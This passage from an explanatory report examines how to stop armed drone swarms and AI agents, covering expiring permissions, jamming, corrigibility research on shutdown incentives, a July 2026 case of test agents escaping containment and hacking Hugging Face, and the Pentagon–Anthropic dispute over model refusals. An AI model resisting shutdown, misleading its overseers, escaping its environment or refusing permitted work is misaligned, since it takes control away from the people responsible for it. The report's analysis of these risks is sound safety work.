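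**Expiring permission.** This is continuing consent with a timer. Computer scientists call it a lease, which *Bodega* (2025), a paper on distributed data systems, defines as a promise that holds for a limited time. A drone would use it as follows:

1. Before launch, the crew loads a permission to attack that lasts, say, 45 seconds.
2. The operator's console sends a renewal every ten seconds.
3. Each valid renewal gives the drone another 45 seconds.
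4. If the time runs out, the drone makes its weapons safe and goes to its safe state.

To stop the swarm, the operator stops sending renewals. The drones don't have to receive anything.

**Limits loaded before launch.** A time limit gives a drone permission that expires and can't be renewed. An area limit makes a drone turn back or shut down at a boundary. The Melbourne drones flew back if they crossed the boundary, and their motors cut out if they didn't get inside again. False satellite signals can defeat an area limit, whereas a time limit needs only a clock.

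| Method | Jamming blocks only the operator's link | Jamming blocks every link | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast stop | Drones in the jammed area carry on | All drones carry on | It can't reach a drone that is out of contact |
| Relay | Drones with a neighbour in contact stop | Drones that have not yet received the message carry on | Neighbours can spread old orders too |
| Expiring permission | Drones stop when their time runs out, unless neighbours pass on renewals | Drones stop when their time runs out | Sound missions end as well |
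| Limits loaded before launch | Drones stop at the limit | Drones stop at the limit | Nobody can end the mission earlier |

### Two hundred drones and a jammer

Suppose an operator has to stop 200 drones, and each has a 0.95 chance of receiving a broadcast. On average, 10 miss it. If the operator sends three broadcasts and a drone's chance of missing each one is independent of the others, the expected number that miss all three is

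200 × 0.05³ = 0.025

In other words, about one attempt in 40 would leave a drone flying.

This calculation assumes that a drone's misses are independent, which may not hold under jamming. If a jammer blocks the signal to 20 of the 200 drones, they miss all three broadcasts, and the expected number still flying is 20 + 180 × 0.05³, or just over 20. Repeating a message makes up for random losses, but not for jamming that lasts through every repeat. A drone at the edge of the jammed area might be able to relay the message to some of the 20 if it is much closer to them than the jammer is, but the operator can't count on that.

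Permission that expires unless renewed handles this case. The operator broadcasts the stop command and stops renewing permission. Most of the other 180 drones stop at once. The 20 behind the jammer lose permission within 45 seconds of the last renewal they received, so they have already lost it if the jamming began more than 45 seconds before the stop command.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the drones attack. If each finds and attacks a target after ten minutes on average, with the same chance of doing so in each second, one or two of the 20 would attack within the 45 seconds. If the only protection were a time limit with 30 minutes left to run, about 19 would attack before it expired.

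Clock errors hardly matter over such short periods, since a cheap clock that gains ten seconds a day is off by only about five milliseconds after 45 seconds. *Bodega* describes the standard precaution, in which the holder treats the lease as over slightly early and the grantor waits slightly longer than the full term before relying on its end. Message delays matter more. If a drone starts its 45 seconds when a renewal arrives, a neighbour that holds the message for a minute before relaying it can extend a permission that should have ended. Each renewal should therefore carry a fixed expiry time, and the crew should synchronise the drones' clocks before launch.

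### What expiring permission costs

A drone whose permission runs out stops even if nothing is wrong. This is rare if renewals are lost only at random, because the drone has to miss four in a row, and the chance of missing any particular four is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. With 200 drones flying for 40 minutes, it would happen about once every three or four missions.

A drone that lost its permission only because a renewal didn't arrive could safely regain it with the next renewal, since nobody ordered the drone to stop. If someone deliberately stopped it, it should need the same separate rearming step as a single weapon.

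Jamming makes expiring permission halt many more drones unnecessarily. Suppose a jammer blocks 20 of the 200 drones on every mission, and one mission in 100 needs stopping. Over 100 missions, expiring permission halts 20 drones that should stop and 1,980 that shouldn't, or 99 unnecessary halts for each necessary one. If the jammer covers the whole swarm, the swarm achieves nothing. A commander defending a town full of civilians might accept these losses, but one trying to stop a tank column in open country probably wouldn't.

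Longer permissions help only when the jamming is brief. A three-minute permission lets a drone continue through two minutes of jamming, but stopping it can then take up to three minutes. Crews could set the length for each mission, with short permissions near towns and longer ones over open sea.

*T-Lease* (2021), a paper on secure computing, describes a design with a similar trade-off. The design aims to prevent anyone from holding an invalid lease, even when an attacker interferes, but it guarantees progress for leaseholders only when there is no attacker. If a drone authenticates each renewal of its permission, an enemy with a jammer can therefore end its mission but can't extend that permission.

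### Stopping part of a swarm

An operator may want to remove one faulty drone and leave the rest flying. When one drone flew away from the Melbourne crew, the copilot took control of it with a hand controller, and the pilot told him to disarm it, which cuts the motors. The pilot also tried to bring back the drones with the most serious errors one at a time. Handling drones individually works for one or two but takes too long for a large swarm. At an assumed five seconds each, 400 drones would take 33 minutes, while these drones could hover for about 26 minutes at most.

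When an operator removes one drone from a self-organising swarm, the others may compensate for its loss. *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (2019) describes robots that treat a neighbour as inactive when its status messages cease, after which one of the remaining robots moves to bridge the gap. Brown and Adams's drones can swap places automatically when a battery runs low, and the replacement finishes the task. This is useful in a search, but if an operator grounds a drone because it is heading for an ambulance, a second drone might take over the attack. The stop command has to cancel the task across the swarm as well as ground the drone.

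Removing a drone can also endanger the others. If it was relaying messages, the drones beyond it may lose contact. If it was monitoring for aircraft, the others may keep flying with no indication that the monitoring has stopped. Before launch, a programme should list what each drone does for its neighbours and test the swarm with each of those drones missing.

Sometimes many drones share the same faulty software. If 120 of the 200 run the faulty version, the operator needs an accurate record of which drones they are and a command that reaches only those 120. Fixing them takes longer than stopping them. Taranta and colleagues could update 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes, so 120 would take three batches and up to 45 minutes, not including tests.

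Learning during a mission makes this kind of partial stop less reliable. The Pentagon wants drones in its Swarm Forge programme to be able to adjust confidence thresholds and target types in the field, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). Two drones that took off with identical software might then classify the same lorry differently an hour later. A command to stop every drone running version 7 would stop some that were working correctly, and it could miss drones on version 8 that had begun making the same mistake. Unless the drones reported their current settings, the operator would have to stop them all.

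Stopping a whole swarm can be more dangerous than letting it finish. On 21 December 2024, show drones collided over a lake in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a child in the face and chest. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* records that the pilot considered the steps needed to pause the show and recover the drones, and judged it safest to let the rest continue. They landed without further incident, but with less protection for the audience than he had planned, because the whole show was seven degrees out of line and the boundary meant to keep drones away from the spectators was too close to them.

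Recalling every drone at once is risky too. The ATSB noted that a return command to the whole Melbourne swarm would probably have caused multiple collisions. Brown and Adams's drones had to stay five metres apart in the launch zone because their satellite positions could be off by that much. A drone with no clear path home had to hover, which drained its battery. If the team's 139 aircraft had landed one at a time, ten seconds apart, the last would have waited 23 minutes, but their batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. A swarm therefore needs several landing areas, or its drones must save power for landing, which shortens every mission.

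### What developers have published about stopping swarms

Taranta and colleagues describe a swarm at Fort Campbell in November 2021 in which one operator controlled 174 vehicles, 84 of them aircraft. The operator could order every aircraft to land and disarm immediately over a radio channel separate from the main network. This avoids the congestion of all the aircraft returning at once, but they come down wherever they happen to be, which would be a serious problem over a busy road. The order also doesn't stop the ground vehicles.

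The emergency channel and the main network both used the 2.4 GHz band. Some of the radios could also use a second band, but at least one model carried by the aircraft could not. An enemy jamming 2.4 GHz could have blocked both ordinary commands and the emergency stop to aircraft carrying that model. A combat version should put the emergency channel in a different band and give the drones permissions that expire, in case an enemy jams that band too.

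Accounts of more recent military trials concentrate on launching and coordinating swarms. In January 2026, US troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, sent four small drones towards inflatable tanks, in what officials called the first swarm attack with live explosives on American soil. One drone led the other three, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). According to the software company Auterion's account in Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal effects while software handled navigation. DefenseScoop doesn't report whether the operator could call the drones off, or what the other three would have done if they had lost their leader. Having a leader might make it easy to stop the whole group with one command, but losing it might leave three armed drones without instructions.

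The demonstration was part of Swarm Forge, a programme intended to have tested swarms ready for military units within 90 days. According to DefenseScoop, the programme asked industry for decentralised control, "minimal operator intervention", "adaptive and emergent behaviors", operation under jamming, and "meaningful human command". DefenseScoop's account mentions no requirement for an abort or recall. Drones from different manufacturers are meant to work together, which reduces the chance that one software fault affects them all but requires every drone to respond to the same stop command. ExecutiveGov reports that the programme maintains human oversight but does not explain how an operator would stop a swarm.

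Accounts of two other trials from 2026 leave the same gap. *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* (EIN Presswire) describes US Africa Command's test of a defensive swarm that launches once a person approves the engagement, but it doesn't cover recalling the swarm after launch. British, American and Australian soldiers flew swarms on Salisbury Plain, using software that divided a search area among the drones (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). *Strength in swarms* (British Army, 2026) explains that the three countries had to agree on what a swarm may do before it acts, and that each country's server passed information to the others. It doesn't mention whether a stop command could travel the same way.

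The swarms may still have a stop mechanism. Test ranges normally require a way to end a flight, and armies may keep the details secret so that enemies can't exploit them. But a range's safety equipment may not be on the fielded drone, so a buyer should ask which parts of the stop mechanism will remain. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be a natural body to set a common requirement.

Voice control could add another weak point. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) describes a $100 million Pentagon prize for swarms that obey spoken commands. OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's words into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). A spoken "stop" would still have to pass through that software, which might misinterpret a shout over gunfire, so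 the operator would also need a separate stop button.

### Drones that finish an attack after losing their link

The British Army notes that the war in Ukraine has shown how skilled enemies have become at jamming the signals between drones and their pilots, and it expects AI to help swarms get around this. Single attack drones widely use terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the video picture and the drone's software tracks it and steers towards it. If the link fails during the last few hundred metres, the drone still completes the attack.

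A drone can be programmed to continue its attack if it loses the link to its operator, whereas expiring permission would make it stop. Continuing prevents an enemy from protecting every target with a jammer. The link is most likely to fail close to the target, where the drone is low and any jammer is near. The Pentagon's directive permits the drone to continue as long as an operator selected the target.

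The two approaches can be combined by requiring a drone to have a valid permission when it begins its final attack, then giving it a fixed time to finish. At 25 metres a second, a drone that starts 500 metres away needs 20 seconds. Jamming during those 20 seconds wouldn't save the target, but a drone that lost contact earlier couldn't begin an attack once its permission had run out. The danger is limited to changes during the 20 seconds, in which a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could cover 280 metres and pull up beside the target.

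The time limit doesn't help if the software loses the target and starts tracking something else. Smoke might hide a missile launcher for three seconds, and the tracker might lock onto an ambulance parked beside it. The drone should break off its attack if it can't confirm that it is following the same object. In a swarm, it also shouldn't pass the target to a neighbour after losing its link to the operator, because the neighbour would begin a new attack that no operator could call off.

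## Whether an AI system will accept being switched off

When a drone in a swarm misses a stop command, the cause is usually a hill, a jammer or a fault. The Pentagon's governable principle seems to be written as if these were the only kinds of obstacle. It describes what people can do to a system and treats the system itself as passive.

An AI system that plans its own actions could interfere with being stopped well before it has to obey a command to stop. It could leave an awkward fact out of a report so that nobody detects a problem, or give its operator reasons to carry on. The Defense Innovation Board acknowledged this worry in 2019, but the principle doesn't ask designers to test for it.

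### Why a goal can conflict with an off switch

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four conditions. The system must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report them. And it must preserve people's ability to shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems.

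Soares and colleagues doubt that systems will be corrigible by default, because a system that picks whatever action best serves its goal will usually achieve more if it keeps running. This does not require a survival instinct. A drone planner with the goal of finding ten missile launchers finds none after a shutdown, so anything that makes a shutdown less likely raises its expected score. Soares and colleagues note that simple programs are easy to shut down with a button. Shutdown becomes harder when a system is capable enough to consider ways around the button.

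An obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down, but the reward has to be exactly right. Suppose a planner scores 10 for a completed mission and 2 for shutting down on command, and there is an even chance that its operator will press the button. Its expected score is 6. If it could spend 1 point on persuading the operator, and so cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent, its expected score would rise to 8.2. With a reward of 20 for shutting down, the planner would gain by provoking the operator into pressing the button, perhaps by misbehaving. Only a reward of 10 removes both incentives. (The figures are invented.)

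Soares and colleagues examined a method called utility indifference, which makes a system indifferent to shutdown by compensating it for whatever it would have expected to score if it had kept running. The system then shuts down when the button is pressed, and it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. But it also won't give up any of its score, however little, to ensure that the machines it controls stop too. A planner that wrote the flight instructions for 50 drones would leave out their stop function if that saved a second.

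The compensation can also give a system an incentive to cause its own shutdown. In one example from the paper, a system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, which averages 5. If the system arranges to be shut down on tails, it stays on only when the coin lands heads, so the formula credits it with 10 either way. A military system built this way might switch itself off whenever a battle went badly, which is when its users would need it most.

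### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. It treats a press of the switch as evidence about what the human wants.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a planning agent is considering a strike on a vehicle. With probability 0.7 the vehicle is a missile launcher and the strike is worth +10. With probability 0.3 it is an ambulance and the strike is worth −20. Acting at once is worth

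0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Switching itself off is worth 0. An overseer who never errs will allow the strike on a launcher and stop the strike on an ambulance, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent does best by waiting, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

If the overseer makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This drops below 1 once e exceeds 6/13, or about 0.46, so in this example it is worth waiting for an overseer who is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

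A more confident agent tolerates much less operator error. If it puts the chance of an ambulance at 5 per cent, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so acting at once is better when the operator's error rate, e, exceeds about 0.095. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. An overconfident targeting system might similarly ignore a tired operator's attempt to switch it off, even when the operator was right.

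(A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the original game, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible, because a very unsure agent is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from, which is a problem for anyone building a system to plan a whole campaign.

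The game also leaves out any loss from waiting. If the risk that the launcher fires while the agent waits lowers the expected score by more than 6 points, the agent does better not to wait, even for a perfect overseer. Designers of air defences would often face this problem.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a human wants to delete some files using a program the AI would run. The human knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the program's code was written for. Running old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running new code is worth −5 on the old system and +5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

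If the AI always waits, the human can judge only by the operating system, and the best average result is 1. If the AI runs old code at once and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes does better by bypassing the off switch. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can sometimes make the AI defer less. A military planning system that combined thousands of sensor feeds would know many things its operator didn't, so this objection matters more for armed forces than most other objections do.

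The agent may also have the wrong goal. Suppose programmers forget to count harm to civilians, and the agent values a strike on the ambulance at +5 instead of −20. The agent then calculates that acting at once is worth 8.5, while waiting for an overseer who stops every strike on an ambulance is worth 7. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that similar programming errors can remove the incentive to obey shutdown commands. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent may not value learning, or may not be certain of learning what people prefer. The game is good evidence that uncertainty can help, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent with a badly specified goal will accept being switched off, and a badly specified goal is a common reason for wanting to stop an agent.

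### Systems that learn from interruptions

A system with no plan to avoid its off switch could still learn to avoid it by trial and error. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going out falls to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Similarly, a drone that kept losing rewards because operators recalled it near towns might learn to prefer places where they couldn't see it well.

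Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do, so that it ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that one common learning method, Q-learning, has this property under standard conditions. Q-learning values each step by the best action the system could take next, whatever it actually does. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action the system actually takes next, including one that an operator forces on it, so interruptions affect what the system learns. A small change to Sarsa prevents this. They left open whether every learning method can be fixed so easily, and named policy search, which adjusts a system's behaviour directly, as a doubtful case.

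Their proof has a drawback for weapons because it allows some presses of the button to have no effect during learning, so that the system can explore enough. The share of presses that work rises towards 100 per cent, but under one schedule that satisfies the proof, about 7 per cent would still fail after a million steps, though designers could choose a lower figure. An armed drone should therefore do this kind of learning in simulation or on a range with a separate cut-off, and its stop should work every time in the field. The proof also assumes that the designers have given the system the right rewards.

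### The shutdown problem and its critics

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley poses the engineering problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably choose to prevent the press if it expects to do better by continuing to operate.

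In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the proof leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The agent learns from the request that continuing may be harmful, and if it cares about people's wishes, it will also count disobedience as a bad outcome in itself. One of Thornley's assumptions rules out the second response, because it makes the agent indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button if the results are the same.

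Thornley replies that training an agent to dislike tampering would be difficult. Thorstad answers that such training is needed only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. A related paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that a theorem about what most possible goals would favour reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

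These are reasonable objections to Thorstad's main target, the claim that AI will probably resist shutdown on the way to destroying humanity. They are less reassuring about weapons. An agent that ignored one stop command in 1,000 would hardly threaten humanity, but it could kill dozens of people. A military buyer needs evidence that the agent obeys reliably, and finding flaws in a proof that it will disobey doesn't provide that.

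The proposed solutions also have drawbacks. One, which builds on Thornley's work, trains agents to have no preference between running for a long time and a short time, while still doing as well as possible in whatever time they have. According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way to collect coins on a grid, and the agents came close to the ideal in both respects.

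Thorstad objects that running longer is often useful. If pressing a button lengthens a game from two moves to five, an ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while an agent that is fully neutral about how long it runs presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. A drone with such preferences might also do little to avoid enemy fire, since a missile shortens its operation just as an off switch does. Its designers would have to distinguish a commander's order to stop from every other way of ending the flight.

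In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this avoids some dangerous incentives and gives early warning of dangerous abilities. The usual objection is that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think they can answer this objection, but the design would be risky in an armed system, which could get itself switched off by firing on the wrong targets.

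### Which military systems this concerns

Whether a system will accept being switched off doesn't matter much for most weapons now in service. For example, an air-defence gun with fixed rules can't plan to keep firing, although it can fail to stop.

| System | Could it work against a stop? | What a programme should check |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence gun with fixed rules | No | Wiring, brakes and the radio link |
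| Drone with fixed image-recognition software | No, though it may attack the wrong object | Recognition errors and an independent stop |
| Drone that keeps learning from rewards in the field | It might learn to avoid interruptions | How the learning method treats an interruption |
| Planning agent built on a large language model | Possibly, if it can reach the stop or influence the people who use it | Its accounts, network access and messages to operators |

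A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it use software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal over several steps. A military agent might read intelligence reports, draft a plan and send tasks to drones. In tests that Thorstad reviews, some leading models interfered with their own shutdown, although clearer instructions greatly reduced or ended this. None of those tests involved weapons or significant harm, so they show that a model can interfere with its shutdown but not how often a military agent would.

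Such an agent also makes the safe state harder to define. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system that has begun to construct a building should, when shut down, halt its heavy machinery at once, possibly endangering people nearby, or finish making the site safe. A planner that has already sent out 50 drones raises the same problem. Switching off the planner doesn't recall the drones, and may remove the only software with a record of where all of them are going.

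### Containing many agents in July 2026

A civilian incident gives some idea of the work needed to stop many agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI contained the agents after an alert on 19 July.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six software units the agents had created, disabled 311 file repositories the agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had set up. OpenAI also blocked the test from running and cut off network access. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version the earlier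 sweep had missed.

It took ten days, in a company that controlled its own computers and had outside experts to help. Much of the work was finding copies of the model, accounts and channels of communication. An armed force whose agents ran on the networks of several services, contractors and allies would probably find this harder. It would need an up-to-date list of every copy and account before an emergency.

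The account of the containment comes from OpenAI itself. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two independent research firms to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, before the containment began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Detecting the problem and deciding to stop were therefore weak points, as they were with Patriot. In a separate post, OpenAI concluded that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which is an argument for automatic stops.

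### How urgent the problem is

There is a good case that corrigibility has little bearing on the weapons armed forces now use. Neither the Patriot accidents nor the one at Lohatlha involved a machine that worked against its crew. A programme with a limited budget would probably save more lives by improving displays, training and radio links than by studying machine incentives, because these weapons have none. Even Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button as a simplified model and did not expect to install their solutions in real machines.

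The opposing case rests on what armed forces are starting to buy. The Pentagon already contracts for commercial AI models, and its April 2026 targeting doctrine describes a more active future role for AI. An agent that controls no weapon could still cause harm by sending a misleading summary to the person deciding whether to stop an attack. A runtime monitor that checks a drone's position and speed would not detect this. NSPM-11's controllability requirement would cover such an agent, but operators can't correct a problem if the agent's reports hide it from them.

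Each view is right about some systems, depending on whether the system can plan and has access to anything that affects its own shutdown. Buyers can limit that access now by keeping the shutdown control on a separate network, denying the agent any account that could change it, and giving the operator a source of information that the agent doesn't write.

Soares and colleagues would consider barriers around the stop function inadequate. They think it unwise to build a system that has reasons to resist its creators and then rely on barriers to contain it, because a clever enough system may get past them. This is a strong argument against giving such a system control of weapons, but a weaker one against the barriers, which need few resources and would also protect the stop function from ordinary software faults.

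## Deciding who may switch a system off

Denying an AI agent access to its own off switch does not settle which people should have access. The ability to stop a system is separate from the authority to do so. People have the ability if they have a working control and a link to the system, and the authority if their orders, the law or a contract allow them to use that control. The headquarters above the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado presumably had the authority to order the battery to hold its fire, but could reach it only through a neighbouring battery's radio. A gunner sitting next to a power switch may have the ability but not the authority, if orders forbid taking the gun out of action without permission.

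The Pentagon's governable principle requires the ability but doesn't mention the authority, so each programme has to allocate it. There are six main candidates.

| Possible holder | What it tends to know | Its usual ability to stop the system | Main risk of giving it authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the console shows now | Direct | Stops a sound defence in a panic |
| Local commander | The mission and nearby friendly forces | Through the operator | Is busy elsewhere when the fault appears |
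| Higher headquarters | Ceasefires, political limits, reports from other units | Through several links | Acts late, or interferes in a fight it can't see |
| Developer | How the software fails, including for other customers | Only if it runs the system or has access to it | Uses the switch to influence the customer's policy |
| Exporting state | Faults across every country's fleet | Mostly indirect, through updates and spare parts | Disarms a customer during a quarrel |
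| Coalition partner | What its own troops and sensors see | Usually none | Blocks attacks it disagrees with |

Giving all six a shutdown button would catch more faults but stop many more sound missions. Suppose each holder notices a real fault half the time and wrongly stops one sound mission in 100, independently of the others. One holder misses 50 per cent of faults, while six together miss under 2 per cent. But wrongful stops rise from 1 per cent of missions to nearly 6. If one mission in 1,000 goes wrong, the five extra holders save about one more bad mission in every 2,000, and ruin about 97 sound ones. (The figures are invented.)

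It makes sense to give the operator and the local commander different powers. The operator should normally be able to stop the system without losing time asking permission, and the commander should decide when to restart it. A commander who learns of a stop at once can quickly reverse a bad one. During a missile attack, even a quick reversal may come too late, so the commander might reserve the decision to switch off the whole defence while leaving the operator free to break off a single engagement.

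### What NSPM-11 takes away from vendors

In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that also ordered an update of the weapons directive, the White House ruled out letting the developer decide to switch a system off. Agencies must make sure that neither companies nor adversaries can block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable it, degrade its performance or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

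The grammar leaves it unclear whether approval could make any of these capabilities acceptable or only the capability to modify. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), supports the more permissive reading, in which a vendor could disable a system with prior approval. It also applies the ban to any entity, "commercial or otherwise". Read literally, that includes allies, whom the memorandum's clause doesn't mention.

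The clause concerns what a vendor is able to do, so a promise not to use a hidden switch wouldn't be enough. Agencies may enforce it through contracts "or other means", and they will probably need both, since forbidding a switch in a contract doesn't help an agency find one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes the demand as no "kill switches", backed by contract termination. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

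The vendor clause is consistent with the governable principle and NSPM-11's own controllability requirement. Both call for a way to intervene in a system, and the clause leaves the power to switch it off with the government.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the vendor may be the first to learn of a fault. Suppose a developer discovers on a Sunday night, from another customer's report, that its software labels hospital generators as mobile radars. It could stop every copy within minutes if it had its own switch, but instead it has to find an official who can. When OpenAI contained its agents in July 2026, it could shut the models down itself because it controlled the computers, but on a military network it could only have given advice. A contract should therefore require the vendor to report serious faults within hours, and name a duty officer with the authority to act on the report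 at any time of day.

The clause also covers some companies that don't make AI. A cloud provider can disable a model by switching off the servers it runs on, no matter who trained the model. To remove that capability entirely, the government would have to run the computers itself. A second provider on standby would make a shutdown less harmful but wouldn't prevent one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

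A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic earlier in 2026 was partly about how much control a vendor keeps after delivery. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in late 2025 to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

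Anthropic presented the limits as a matter of reliability as well as values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon in January that the company's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that it wasn't second-guessing military operations. In a public statement on 26 February he accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said some uses were beyond what the technology could "safely and reliably do". He had also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

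Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on 27 February that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions.

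Michael later traced that last claim to a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department there to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to waiting for a company's answer during an operation. But the limit at issue was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company couldn't see how the Department was using the model.

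The Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California and vacated the first designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the statute covered covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over contract terms.

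The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. The national security version of Claude has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores. Michael had declared on 17 March that the company was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from updates.

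The government's better argument was about updates. Anthropic can't patch a deployed model, so it has to train a replacement, which the Department and its contractors test before use. The government feared that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" replacement. Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could try the same, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, by contrast, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes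 Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Department considered authorised. The majority held that the company's motives didn't matter under this statute.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This seems to be the 2025 case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also considered. In that case, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode is weak evidence about the national security version, but it shows that a model can stop doing lawful work without anyone switching it off. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the statute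 as requiring malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the two rulings can coexist, since the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California result under its own statute.

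The courts disagreed much more about the law than about the technology. Neither based its ruling on Anthropic having an off switch. Anthropic could still influence the model through training and new versions, as any developer of such a model can. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to prefer another supplier, and Lin agreed it was free to choose one, but a new supplier would also have influence through training.

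NSPM-11's clause clearly covers live access and unapproved changes, but it is less clear on refusals that are already in a model when the government accepts it. A buyer can address such refusals by testing the model on the tasks it will perform. If a planning agent might refuse halfway through a mission, its drones also need a safe state that doesn't depend on the agent.

### Remote disabling of exported aircraft

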